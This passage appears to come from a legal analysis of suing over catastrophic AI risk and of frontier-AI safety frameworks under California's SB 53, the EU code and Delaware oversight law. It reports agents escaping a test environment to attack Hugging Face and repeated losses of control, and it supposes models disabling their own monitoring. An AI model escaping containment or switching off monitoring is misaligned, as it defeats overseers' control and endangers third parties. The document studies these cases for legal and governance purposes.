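Opponents also failed in Europe. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) reports that a Swiss court dismissed one claim because a treaty gives CERN immunity there, and that the European Court of Human Rights refused to halt the project in a short email that gave no reasons. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected another complaint in February 2010. It held that the complainant had to explain coherently how the experiments could cause the alleged harm, even if that harm was the destruction of the Earth.

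### Who can sue over a risk to everyone

The Ninth Circuit applied the usual federal test for standing, which requires a plaintiff to show a concrete injury or a credible threat of one, a causal link to the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that a court order would help. An injury doesn't fail this test just because many people share it. When the risk is remote and global, it is hard to show that the threat is credible enough.

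Courts have sometimes let plaintiffs sue over a small probability of harm. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-destroying pesticide that gave each person about a one-in-200,000 lifetime chance of non-fatal skin cancer. The group had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them could expect to become ill. The Supreme Court was stricter in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), a logging case, holding that a statistical likelihood of harm to some unidentified member was not enough to let a group sue. Mank (2010) predicted that the ruling would most affect the Ninth Circuit, which had been more generous to plaintiffs, and argued that a "realistic threat" of harm would be a better test.

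A plaintiff suing over the risk of extinction doesn't have to guess which member of a group will die, because everyone would. But the court in *NRDC* also relied on an accepted estimate of how many people would fall ill, and no such estimate exists for human extinction. The most useful precedent for a plaintiff may be *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court allowed a state to challenge the agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases. The majority wrote that the risk of catastrophic harm, "though remote, is nevertheless real", and that reducing it somewhat was enough for the suit to proceed. However, the Court gave weight to the facts that Massachusetts was a state and was already losing coastline, neither of which would apply to a private citizen worried about AI.

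In some respects that citizen would have a better case than Wagner. Most leading developers are American companies that can be sued in American courts, and they control their own models. A researcher's published estimate that AI could kill everyone would help show a credible threat. The developer would reply that stopping one company achieves nothing if its rivals continue. Under *Massachusetts v. EPA*, a court can find that a partial reduction in risk is enough, but the plaintiff would still need evidence that an order against one developer would reduce the total risk at all.

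Federal limits on standing don't bind state courts, so a state attorney general can enforce the state's own AI law there without facing Wagner's main difficulty. But those laws don't let a judge decide from scratch whether a model is too dangerous.

### How a judge could assess the danger

Johnson, a law professor, considered what a judge should have done if one of the collider cases had reached a hearing on the danger itself. American courts rarely issue an injunction, an order to stop doing something, merely because conduct might be negligent. No one knows in advance whether carelessness will injure someone, and safety regulators usually deal with such problems. But Johnson found exceptions. In *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.* (1946), a railway asked a court to stop a mine from removing underground pillars because a landslide might hit a passing train. The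 trial judge refused, considering such a coincidence unlikely. The appeals court reversed the decision, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

A plaintiff usually needs an order before the trial, which may be years away. Johnson used a test under which the plaintiff must raise "serious questions" and show that refusing the order would do much more harm than granting it. The end of the world easily outweighs a delayed experiment, so the case would depend on whether the questions were serious. The test has been harder to meet since *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), a case about naval sonar and whales, in which the Supreme Court held that irreparable harm must be likely, not merely possible. A plaintiff could therefore lose even after persuading a judge that an AI model had a 1% chance of killing everyone.

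Johnson also found that the usual rules on expert evidence fail in these cases. Courts ask whether an expert's theory is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it and whether the field generally accepts it. Nobody can safely test a theory that an experiment will destroy the Earth, and general acceptance means little when the scientists whose acceptance counts want to run the experiment. Cost-benefit analysis was no more reliable. Posner calculated a net loss of $100 million for an earlier accelerator on Long Island, but Johnson got a gain of $1.1 billion by changing two of Posner's guesses, the yearly benefits and the value of a life, by less than half.

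He concluded that a judge who can't check the physics should examine how the scientists reached their assurance of safety. The judge would consider whether:

- the underlying theory might be wrong
- the work might contain errors of calculation, data or reasoning
- group loyalty or wishful thinking might have led people to overlook a danger
- careers, money or ambition might have influenced the result

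Johnson found examples of each in the collider's history. In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 others calculated that the new collider could, if space has extra dimensions. CERN then relied on a theory that small black holes evaporate, until a leading physicist questioned it in 2004. By 2008 the safety argument depended partly on observations of eight white dwarf stars, five of which came from a single paper. Physicists reviewing the Long Island accelerator had calculated a risk of up to one in 5,000 under one set of assumptions, and called this "a comfortable margin of error". They revised the limit to one in 50,000 after a colleague criticised their reasoning.

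Johnson thought a disaster unlikely and took no position on whether a court should have stopped the collider. He admitted that if judges halted anything too complicated to understand, frivolous objectors would control science. His four questions don't remove that danger, since almost any frontier research involves new theory and ambitious people. Courts could sensibly begin by requiring a coherent mechanism, as the German court did, and then apply Johnson's questions to the claims that pass.

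His approach suits AI better than particle physics. Researchers can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack or evades its operator's controls, though they can't test for extinction. General acceptance also favours the developer less strongly, because AI researchers disagree about the danger. In the collider case, the defendants relied on CERN's own experts. AI developers also employ many of the people who know their models best, but some of those employees have publicly warned of catastrophe. A judge could give such a warning extra weight if it ran against the employer's interests. If a case reached discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents, the plaintiff could compare the company's public assurances with what its researchers wrote to one another.

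An AI developer would lack one kind of evidence that CERN had. High-energy particles from space have struck planets and stars for billions of years without destroying them, and those collisions are similar to the ones in CERN's experiment. No comparable evidence exists for an AI system more capable than people. The developer could cite years of releases without catastrophe, but past models were less capable, and the plaintiff could cite the security incidents that developers have reported.

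### Precaution in European and international law

The 1992 Rio Declaration contains the best-known international version of the precautionary principle. It provides that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. EU courts also apply the principle to health and consumer safety.

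Courts still require some evidence of a risk before regulators act on it. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to speed their growth, because resistant bacteria might spread to people. An EU scientific committee had found no immediate risk. Pfizer, the only producer, challenged the ban. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance held that authorities may not act on a purely hypothetical risk based on conjecture, but may act on a risk that scientists have not fully demonstrated if the data available at the time adequately support it. The court upheld the ban because the EU had assessed the evidence and explained why it departed from its committee's advice.

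Under *Pfizer*, the EU could more easily defend limits on a model that helps novices plan a biological attack than limits based only on the risk of human extinction. Laboratory tests can show the biological risk. For extinction through loss of control, the EU would have to rely on controlled experiments and reported incidents, and a developer would argue that inferring a risk of extinction from them is conjecture. But the court didn't require the authorities to put a probability on the risk, and it allowed them to disagree with their own experts if they gave scientific reasons.

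In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law obliges states to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction. They treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law that applies beyond environmental matters. They combine it with the right to life in human rights treaties, which requires states to protect people from private companies as well as from officials. They quote a diplomat from Vanuatu who told climate negotiators in 1991, "The proof, we fear, will kill us," and argue that a government that waits for proof breaches its duty to protect life.

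Some international courts have treated precaution as a duty. In 2011 judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states sponsoring seabed mining must take precautions once they see "plausible indications of potential risks". In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights relied on the precautionary principle when it found that Romania had failed to assess an industrial hazard properly and to inform the public.

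A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006, however, that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty before it. Druzin and colleagues concede that a general reversal of the burden lacks sufficient international support, but they think a reversal would be logical for AI because developers hold most of the information about their models. They also respond to critics such as the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argues that regulation would sacrifice assured benefits to prevent speculative harm.

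The cited rulings concern mines, pollution, food and medicines, so applying them to AI requires further argument. The evidence supports a duty to investigate a plausible threat and cooperate with other states better than it supports a duty to ban or license particular models. Enforcement is also a problem in the United States, which ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights on the basis that the treaty's guarantees, including the right to life, are not enforceable in American courts without further legislation. Gillmor's refusal to apply the European precautionary principle in the collider case suggests that a similar argument about AI would fail there too.

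The principle may be more useful to governments that have already chosen to regulate. In the *Asbestos* case (2001), the World Trade Organization's appeal body held that a country may in good faith base a health measure on the views of a respected minority of scientists. A government that restricted a foreign AI model could make the same argument. However, the ruling concerned trade in goods, and developers mostly sell access to their models as an online service.

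## Writing a safety framework and being held to it

SB 53 leaves developers to write most of the rules on catastrophic risk. Each large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it, and California can seek a penalty from a developer that breaks its own rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own practices because they hold much of the expertise, and then checks what they claim. California still has to settle how detailed a framework must be. A general counsel should draft the framework carefully, because any promise in it may become an enforceable duty.

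### What California requires in a framework

The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics and requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each one, so the developer can choose its own approach. The right-hand column suggests what a clause would need to specify before an outsider could check it.

| Topic in SB 53 | What a checkable clause would specify |
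|---|---|
| Standards and best practices | The standard, its edition and any departures from it |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | The test, the score and who runs it |
| Mitigations | The safeguard that each threshold triggers, and by when |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | Who decides, on what evidence, and what counts as "extensive" |
| Use of third parties | Which models they test, with how much access and time |
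| Updates to the framework | The events that force a review, and what makes a model "substantially modified" |
| Security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) | The kinds of attacker that the controls should stop |
| Critical safety incidents | Who must hear of an incident, and within how many hours |
| Internal governance | The person or committee with power to stop a release |
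| Risk from internal use, including models that circumvent oversight | What the monitoring covers, and which alerts stop a run |

The act covers internal use because a model can do harm before any customer has access to it. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. A framework that dealt only with product releases would not have covered that test.

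Nothing in the list requires a developer to set a maximum level of risk or to withhold a dangerous model. A company could comply with the act by following a framework with very high thresholds and light safeguards.

### Reports on each model and on internal use

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. It can include all this in its system card, the technical document that developers usually publish with a model.

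The act doesn't require a transparency report for a model that a developer only uses internally or gives to outsiders mainly for evaluation, because neither counts as deployment. But a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. The public can't obtain these summaries under the state's public records law.

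The word "any" leaves a gap, because a company that seldom assesses its internal models has little to summarise unless its framework commits it to a timetable. The framework should therefore state when internal assessments take place, for example before staff give a new model access to the company's own code.

### What the European code adds

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI prescribes more of the process. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused.

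A signatory starts by identifying the systemic risks from its model. It must consider the four risks the code names, look for others, and write scenarios for the ones it finds. It then analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could occur, and estimating its probability and severity. The analysis continues after release, when the company must monitor how people use the model.

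Next, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it set in advance. These are normally tiers based on the model's capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached, so that the company has already defined the next level of danger. The company must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. It may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

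Finally, the company sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report justifies the decision to proceed and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. California does not require such a list, but a general counsel could usefully adopt the practice in every jurisdiction, because the list identifies in advance which facts should lead the company to reconsider its decision.

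The code goes beyond SB 53 mainly by requiring a company to decide whether a risk is acceptable and to stop if it isn't. The company still chooses the criteria, so a lenient company can approve a great deal of risk. Under the code, the AI Office receives the framework and reports without redactions, while the public may get only summaries. In California, the public can read the framework, but the state has no routine right to an unredacted copy.

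### How precise to make a promise

A developer drafting its rule on biological weapons could write that it will not release a model if at least 25% of novices in a controlled trial complete the core laboratory tasks with the model's help. Or it could write that it will apply "appropriate safeguards" to models that pose "significant biological risk".

Anyone with the trial results can check whether the company kept the first promise. But a trial takes weeks, a model that helps 24% of novices succeed is hardly safer than one that helps 25%, and better tests may make the rule obsolete. It would be hard to show that the company had broken the second promise, so customers and regulators learn nothing from it. The second promise also gives the company little protection, because after an accident a court would decide what had been "appropriate" already knowing about the disaster.

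SB 53 penalizes developers for breaking the commitments in their safety frameworks but not for making weak ones, which gives their lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. Developers with detailed frameworks therefore take on more legal risk than rivals with thin ones. If a regulator fines the first breach of a precise commitment and ignores frameworks that contain no precise commitments, developers will write vaguer frameworks the following year.

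Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy on the risks of more capable models, shows that a company can drop a precise promise. The first version, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its safety measures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies more on safety roadmaps and published risk reports.

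A serious defence of the change is that total risk may not fall if one careful company stops while others continue, and that a promise a company no longer intends to keep misleads everyone who relies on it. But a commitment is useful mainly when it becomes hard to keep, and competition was already fierce when Anthropic first made this one. The new condition is also harder to check, because Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

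OpenAI kept a clear trigger but left itself more discretion over what happens once a model meets it. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy that predates SB 53, sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, the highest of which is "Critical". The April 2025 version requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused whatever internal work on Astra did not meet tighter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical and said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber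 tools* (2026). Two days later it began releasing a restricted version.

The classification had consequences, which a vague policy would not have guaranteed. Outsiders could see that OpenAI had declared the level and limited access, but they could not easily tell whether the safeguards were good enough, because OpenAI also wrote the standard the safeguards had to meet.

A developer can make a precise commitment that it can keep by writing the exceptions into the rule. For example, it might bar the release of any model above a threshold unless a named committee approves an exception in writing and the company publishes the reasons within seven days. The developer could then respond to a rival's release or a faulty test, but it would have to explain each exception publicly.

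### When a promise becomes a legal duty

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million, depending on severity, each time a large frontier developer fails to comply with its own framework. The act has no good-faith defence for breaking a framework, although an honest mistake would presumably count as less severe.

The act's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers what a large frontier developer says about its compliance with its framework. Good faith is a defence only if the statement was also reasonable in the circumstances. If an executive sincerely believes that the test environments are sealed but has never asked the security team, saying so would be in good faith but not reasonable. Before the company publishes such a claim, the general counsel should get the evidence for it from the people who run the systems and keep a dated copy.

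Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year. They may change them, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Suppose a framework bars the release of any model that scores above 60% on a hacking test, and a new model scores 65%. On the act's wording, the developer could raise the limit to 70%, release the model the same day and publish the change four weeks later. Until then, customers would see the old limit on its website, and the attorney general could argue that this was misleading. It is safer to publish the change before releasing the model, with reasons that would have made sense before anyone saw the score.

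Some developers keep their legal framework separate from their voluntary policy. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and continued to treat its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Dropping the pause pledge from the voluntary policy therefore probably didn't require a justification under the act. But SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so a prosecutor could argue that a voluntary policy the company uses for that purpose is part of the framework, whatever its title. The act's clause on false statements applies to both documents either way.

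A developer can also bind itself by agreement with the state. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO report, describes a binding agreement that OpenAI signed when it restructured in 2025. The agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

### The Midas Project's allegation

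In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. In September the group claimed that OpenAI had violated the act at least three times that year, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy the act. Under the framework, the company assesses each new model for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assigns a risk tier from one to three in each category. The EU code lists the same four risks, so OpenAI apparently wrote one document for both jurisdictions. But the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September gave no tiers and had no sections matching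 the four categories. They reported evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, includes no assessment of loss of control. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told *Fortune* that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are", but that a company then has to follow them.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices aligned with specific regulatory requirements.

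The Midas Project has the stronger argument on the facts as Forlini reports them. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it didn't do what its framework promised. If it assigned them privately, SB 53 still required it to publish a summary of the assessments and their results. OpenAI could answer that its Preparedness evaluations were those assessments under another name, but that defense is weak for loss of control if the evaluations left that risk out. OpenAI might have a better defense for the GPT-5.6 preview if outsiders received that model mainly to evaluate it. A court could also decide that the missing tiers for harmful manipulation don't matter, because manipulation is not one of the causes in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

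Any penalty would be small, at most $3 million if a court counted one violation per release, or $12 million if it counted every missing tier. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by adding a one-page table to each system card, or by stating in the framework that its Preparedness levels would substitute for the tiers.

### The lawsuits that followed

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was already investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. At the end of September he served a subpoena on the company, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI for public nuisance and for breach of the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither claim is for the penalty in SB 53, and the suit centres on the Hugging Face attack and similar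 incidents, so it does not resolve the Midas Project's allegation.

In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that the company assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to comply with its own internal policies and missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI had earlier called the hack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered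 the public* (2026). No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* was published.

The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is 400 times as large, but a company can commit many violations of the Unfair Competition Law. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each violation. A safety claim that a company repeats in brochures, sales emails and blog posts could produce a similar number of violations.

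Private groups can use the same law. In November 2026 Public Citizen and three other non-profits brought a complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' warnings about extinction and argues that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalty, but the act preserves remedies under other laws. A private plaintiff could therefore argue that breaking a safety framework is an "unlawful" practice and ask for an injunction instead. The developer would reply that the legislature meant only the attorney general to enforce the act. A private plaintiff must also have lost money or property, although California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it had to divert staff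 time to counter the practice.

### Redaction

SB 53 allows a developer to redact published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It does not list embarrassment or fear of lawsuits as grounds for redaction. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as the concerns that justified the redaction permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

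If a model helped testers with one difficult step in making a pathogen, the company can redact that step because publishing it would endanger the public. Describing the redaction as "laboratory details that could assist an attacker" is adequate, but just calling it "confidential" is not. The company would struggle to justify redacting the conclusion that the model had crossed a biological threshold, since that doesn't help anyone make a weapon.

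Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) advises developers to set up a review to avoid accidentally disclosing proprietary information. The Wharton business school's guide, *SB 53*, recommends that legal, intellectual property and public affairs staff coordinate the review. Safety researchers should also take part, because they can tell whether a redacted sentence still describes a test fairly.

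The act lets a developer redact the documents it must publish, but this gives the developer no right to withhold material from a subpoena. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

### Legal privilege

General counsel sometimes hope to keep a frank risk assessment confidential by sending it through a lawyer. In American law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made for the purpose of legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied the privilege to information that employees below senior management had given to the company's lawyers. It also held that the privilege does not protect the underlying facts. If a researcher emails the general counsel for advice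 because a model has disabled its monitoring, an opposing lawyer may be unable to obtain the email but can still ask the researcher what the model did.

A related rule protects documents that a party prepares for litigation. After a data breach in 2019, Capital One's outside lawyers had the security firm Mandiant write a report on the causes, and the bank relied on the rule to withhold it. A federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand the report over, because the bank would have needed a similar one for business reasons. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators.

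An AI developer would have an even weaker claim to privilege over a routine assessment of catastrophic risk, because its framework commits it to making the assessment, its managers need the result to decide on a release, and SB 53 requires it to publish a summary. Marking the document "privileged" doesn't change this. A company that gives a privileged document to one agency can also lose the privilege against everyone else, since the Ninth Circuit refused in 2012 to let companies waive it for the government alone. Protection is even narrower in Europe, where the EU's Court of Justice held in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged in the Commission's competition investigations. The Commission may well take the same view when it enforces the AI Act.

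The practical answer is to keep two files. Researchers write the technical assessment for the people who must act on it, knowing that a court may read it. Wharton similarly recommends documenting risk assessments in a form suitable for disclosure. Lawyers write separate advice on what the findings mean for the company's duties, and send it only to those who need it. Telling researchers to leave their worst fears out of the technical file would be a mistake, because the people deciding on a release would not know about them, and any researcher could later testify about both the fears and the instruction to omit them.

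### Signs of a paper exercise

When nobody uses a framework, there are usually signs. The easiest to find from outside is a mismatch in vocabulary, such as the one the Midas Project alleges, where a company publishes one set of categories and reports on its models in another. Timing is another sign. An assessment that staff finished after a model's release can't have informed that release, and a company that raises a threshold just before a model would cross it should give a better explanation than "updated methodology".

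A company's general counsel can ask when the framework last changed a decision. A developer with a weak model may honestly answer "never", but one near the frontier should be able to point to a delayed release, an added safeguard or a cancelled test. Incidents should also affect later decisions. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A lawyer reviewing that record would want to know how many of those incidents led anyone to reassess the risk, and whether the staff who ran the next test knew about them.

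The most reliable way for a company to check that it follows its framework is to pick one released model and, for each clause, ask staff for the test result, the decision and the name of the person who made it. In Illinois, an outside auditor will eventually do the same. If staff can't produce a record, the company should act before the attorney general asks for it, either by starting to perform the step or by removing the promise and publishing its reasons.

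## What directors and officers owe, and to whom

When a developer breaks its safety framework, the company pays any penalty. Its directors and officers are personally liable only if they breach a duty they owe to the company. Delaware law governs those duties for most large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company. Delaware courts usually begin with the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors acted properly if they informed themselves, had no personal stake and acted in good faith. A judge who applies the rule doesn't ask whether the decision was wise. The duty of oversight covers cases where directors missed a serious problem because they had no system for learning of it, or knew about it and did nothing.

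### From Caremark to McDonald's

The duty comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health care company that had paid about $250 million after its staff made illegal payments to doctors. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the modern test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). A claimant must show that the directors set up no reporting system at all, or that they set one up and then consciously ignored it. Either way, the directors must have known they were failing to do their job, so even gross carelessness isn't enough.

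*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a claimant could meet this test. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had spread listeria, and three people died. Managers had received positive tests for years, but the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and did not require managers to report bad results. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food safety regulations, but the court let the claim proceed because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream, and the board itself had made no effort to monitor it.

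In the Boeing case (2021), shareholders sued over two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The court let claims on both parts of the test proceed, and the case settled for $237.5 million.

The McDonald's case (2023) extended the duty to officers. Shareholders alleged that the company's head of human resources had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers must watch for serious problems in their own area and report them upwards, along with any glaring problems outside it. At an AI developer, a head of research who hears that a model has disabled its monitoring and tells nobody could therefore be personally liable. Weeks later, Laster dismissed the case because the directors had responded to the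 harassment. They therefore faced no liability and could decide for themselves whether the company should sue the officer.

### Why most claims fail

An oversight claim belongs to the company, so shareholders have to sue on its behalf. They must first convince the judge that the board can't be trusted to decide whether to sue, usually with specific facts showing that at least half of its members probably face liability themselves. They need those facts before they can question witnesses or demand emails. Shareholders may inspect some company records before suing, but a 2025 amendment largely limits them to formal documents such as minutes and board papers.

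Shareholders must also show more than that directors took a bad business risk. In the Citigroup case (2009), the court dismissed a claim that directors had missed warnings about subprime mortgages, because the duty doesn't make directors liable for misjudging lawful risks. A later claim concerned SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers used to reach thousands of its customers. The full board had heard nothing about cybersecurity for 26 months, but the court dismissed the claim in 2022 because the directors had not acted in bad faith or let the company break the law.

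A few years ago, catastrophic AI risk would have looked much like the cyber risk at SolarWinds. The frontier AI statutes now require large frontier developers to follow their frameworks and report critical safety incidents, so a board with no way of learning whether the company does so is closer to Blue Bell's. Claimants would still have to prove bad faith.

### A board that receives a warning

Suppose a developer's head of safety reports to the board that a new model has learned to switch off its monitoring. She estimates a 2% chance that it will cause mass deaths if staff keep using it internally. Her estimate alone probably wouldn't support an oversight claim, since taking a lawful risk isn't bad faith. But if she adds that the company skipped the review its framework requires before extensive internal use, the board has notice of a legal violation. Directors who knowingly let the violation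 continue would face a serious risk of liability.

A court would look for evidence that the board had a system and used it:

- a safety committee with a written remit covering catastrophic risk and a fixed schedule of meetings (the White House Accord also calls for a board committee)
- a rule listing what managers must report to the committee and how quickly, including failures of containment and missed steps in the framework
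- a direct line from the head of safety to the committee's chair, with regular meetings that the chief executive does not attend
- minutes that record the warning with its 2% figure, the directors' questions, the options they considered, their decision and reasons, and any dissent
- a date for follow-up, and a later minute confirming that managers did what the board ordered

Vague minutes would do little to protect the directors. An entry such as "The board discussed safety" doesn't show that anyone mentioned the monitoring. If a warning reached the chief executive but doesn't appear in the board papers, a claimant will argue that the reporting system didn't exist or didn't work.

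### A lawful gamble with other people's lives

A board could do everything on this list, release a model that kills people, and owe those people nothing. For example, a developer worth $1 trillion might consider a lawful release that would add $5 billion in expected profit but carry a one-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills a million people and bankrupts the company. The shareholders' expected loss from the accident is $1 billion, so they gain $4 billion on average. If each life is valued at $14.2 million, the expected loss from the deaths is $14.2 billion. An informed, disinterested board that approved the release in good faith would probably breach no duty.

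The duty protects the company, so the money from the Boeing settlement went to Boeing, and the families of the 346 dead had to bring their own claims. Shareholders can also keep their profits from a dangerous product. Leo Strine, who wrote the *Marchand* judgment as Delaware's chief justice, rejects the theory that shareholders profit only after everyone else has been paid. He points out in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025) that they often recover their whole investment and more from companies that never pay for the damage they cause.

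One could reply that shareholders would also suffer in a catastrophe, which could kill them or damage the other companies they own. A Meta shareholder made the financial part of this argument in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), claiming that directors should protect investors' wider portfolios. Vice Chancellor Laster dismissed the claim, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company.

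The business judgment rule protects cautious boards too. Directors who delay a release can cite the risk of lawsuits, regulation and lost customers as reasons the delay serves shareholders, and a court will rarely second-guess them. General counsel should make sure the board knows this, because directors sometimes believe the law requires them to maximise the next quarter's profit.

### Whether corporate governance can handle a catastrophe

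In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had no duty to make money for investors, an arrangement Altman had helped design, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Altman returned within five days, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and staff who held valuable equity. Most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*).

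Roberto Tallarita, a corporate law scholar at Harvard, concluded that corporate governance cannot handle catastrophic risk from AI. According to Board Agenda, he argued that unusual corporate structures struggle to contain the profit motive, a tendency the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift". He argued that directors need a positive reason to pursue the social goal as well as independence from investors, and that once an AI system is uncontrollable, it is too late for a board to switch it off. He thought good governance could help during a transition, after which governments must take over. A *Harvard Law Review* note, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), applied the idea to Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

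The events of 2023 support part of this argument. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove Altman but couldn't keep him out, because the company depended on investors' money and on researchers who could leave together. But the dispute wasn't publicly about a dangerous model, and the board explained its decision badly. Directors who could show staff a failed safety test might keep more of their support.

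Strine has more confidence in boards, though he too wants regulation to come first and expects companies to use AI irresponsibly without it. He wants directors to learn exactly how their company makes money from AI and to see the systems working. He cites Enron as a warning, because its supposed protection against a fall in its own share price depended on entities funded with Enron shares. He thinks the directors would have seen the flaw if they had insisted on a plain explanation. He also wants a committee focused on the company's main business, since audit committees are already busy and consist largely of finance experts. Employees, in his view, should have more room to raise concerns.

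These measures would help most where directors would act if they understood the danger, and less where directors understand it but go ahead because a rival will. Strine stresses relevant expertise in choosing directors, while Tallarita wants "cognitive distance", meaning directors who see AI's risks differently from its developers. He thought the board that fired Altman may have had too little distance because it included so many AI experts.

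### Public benefit corporations

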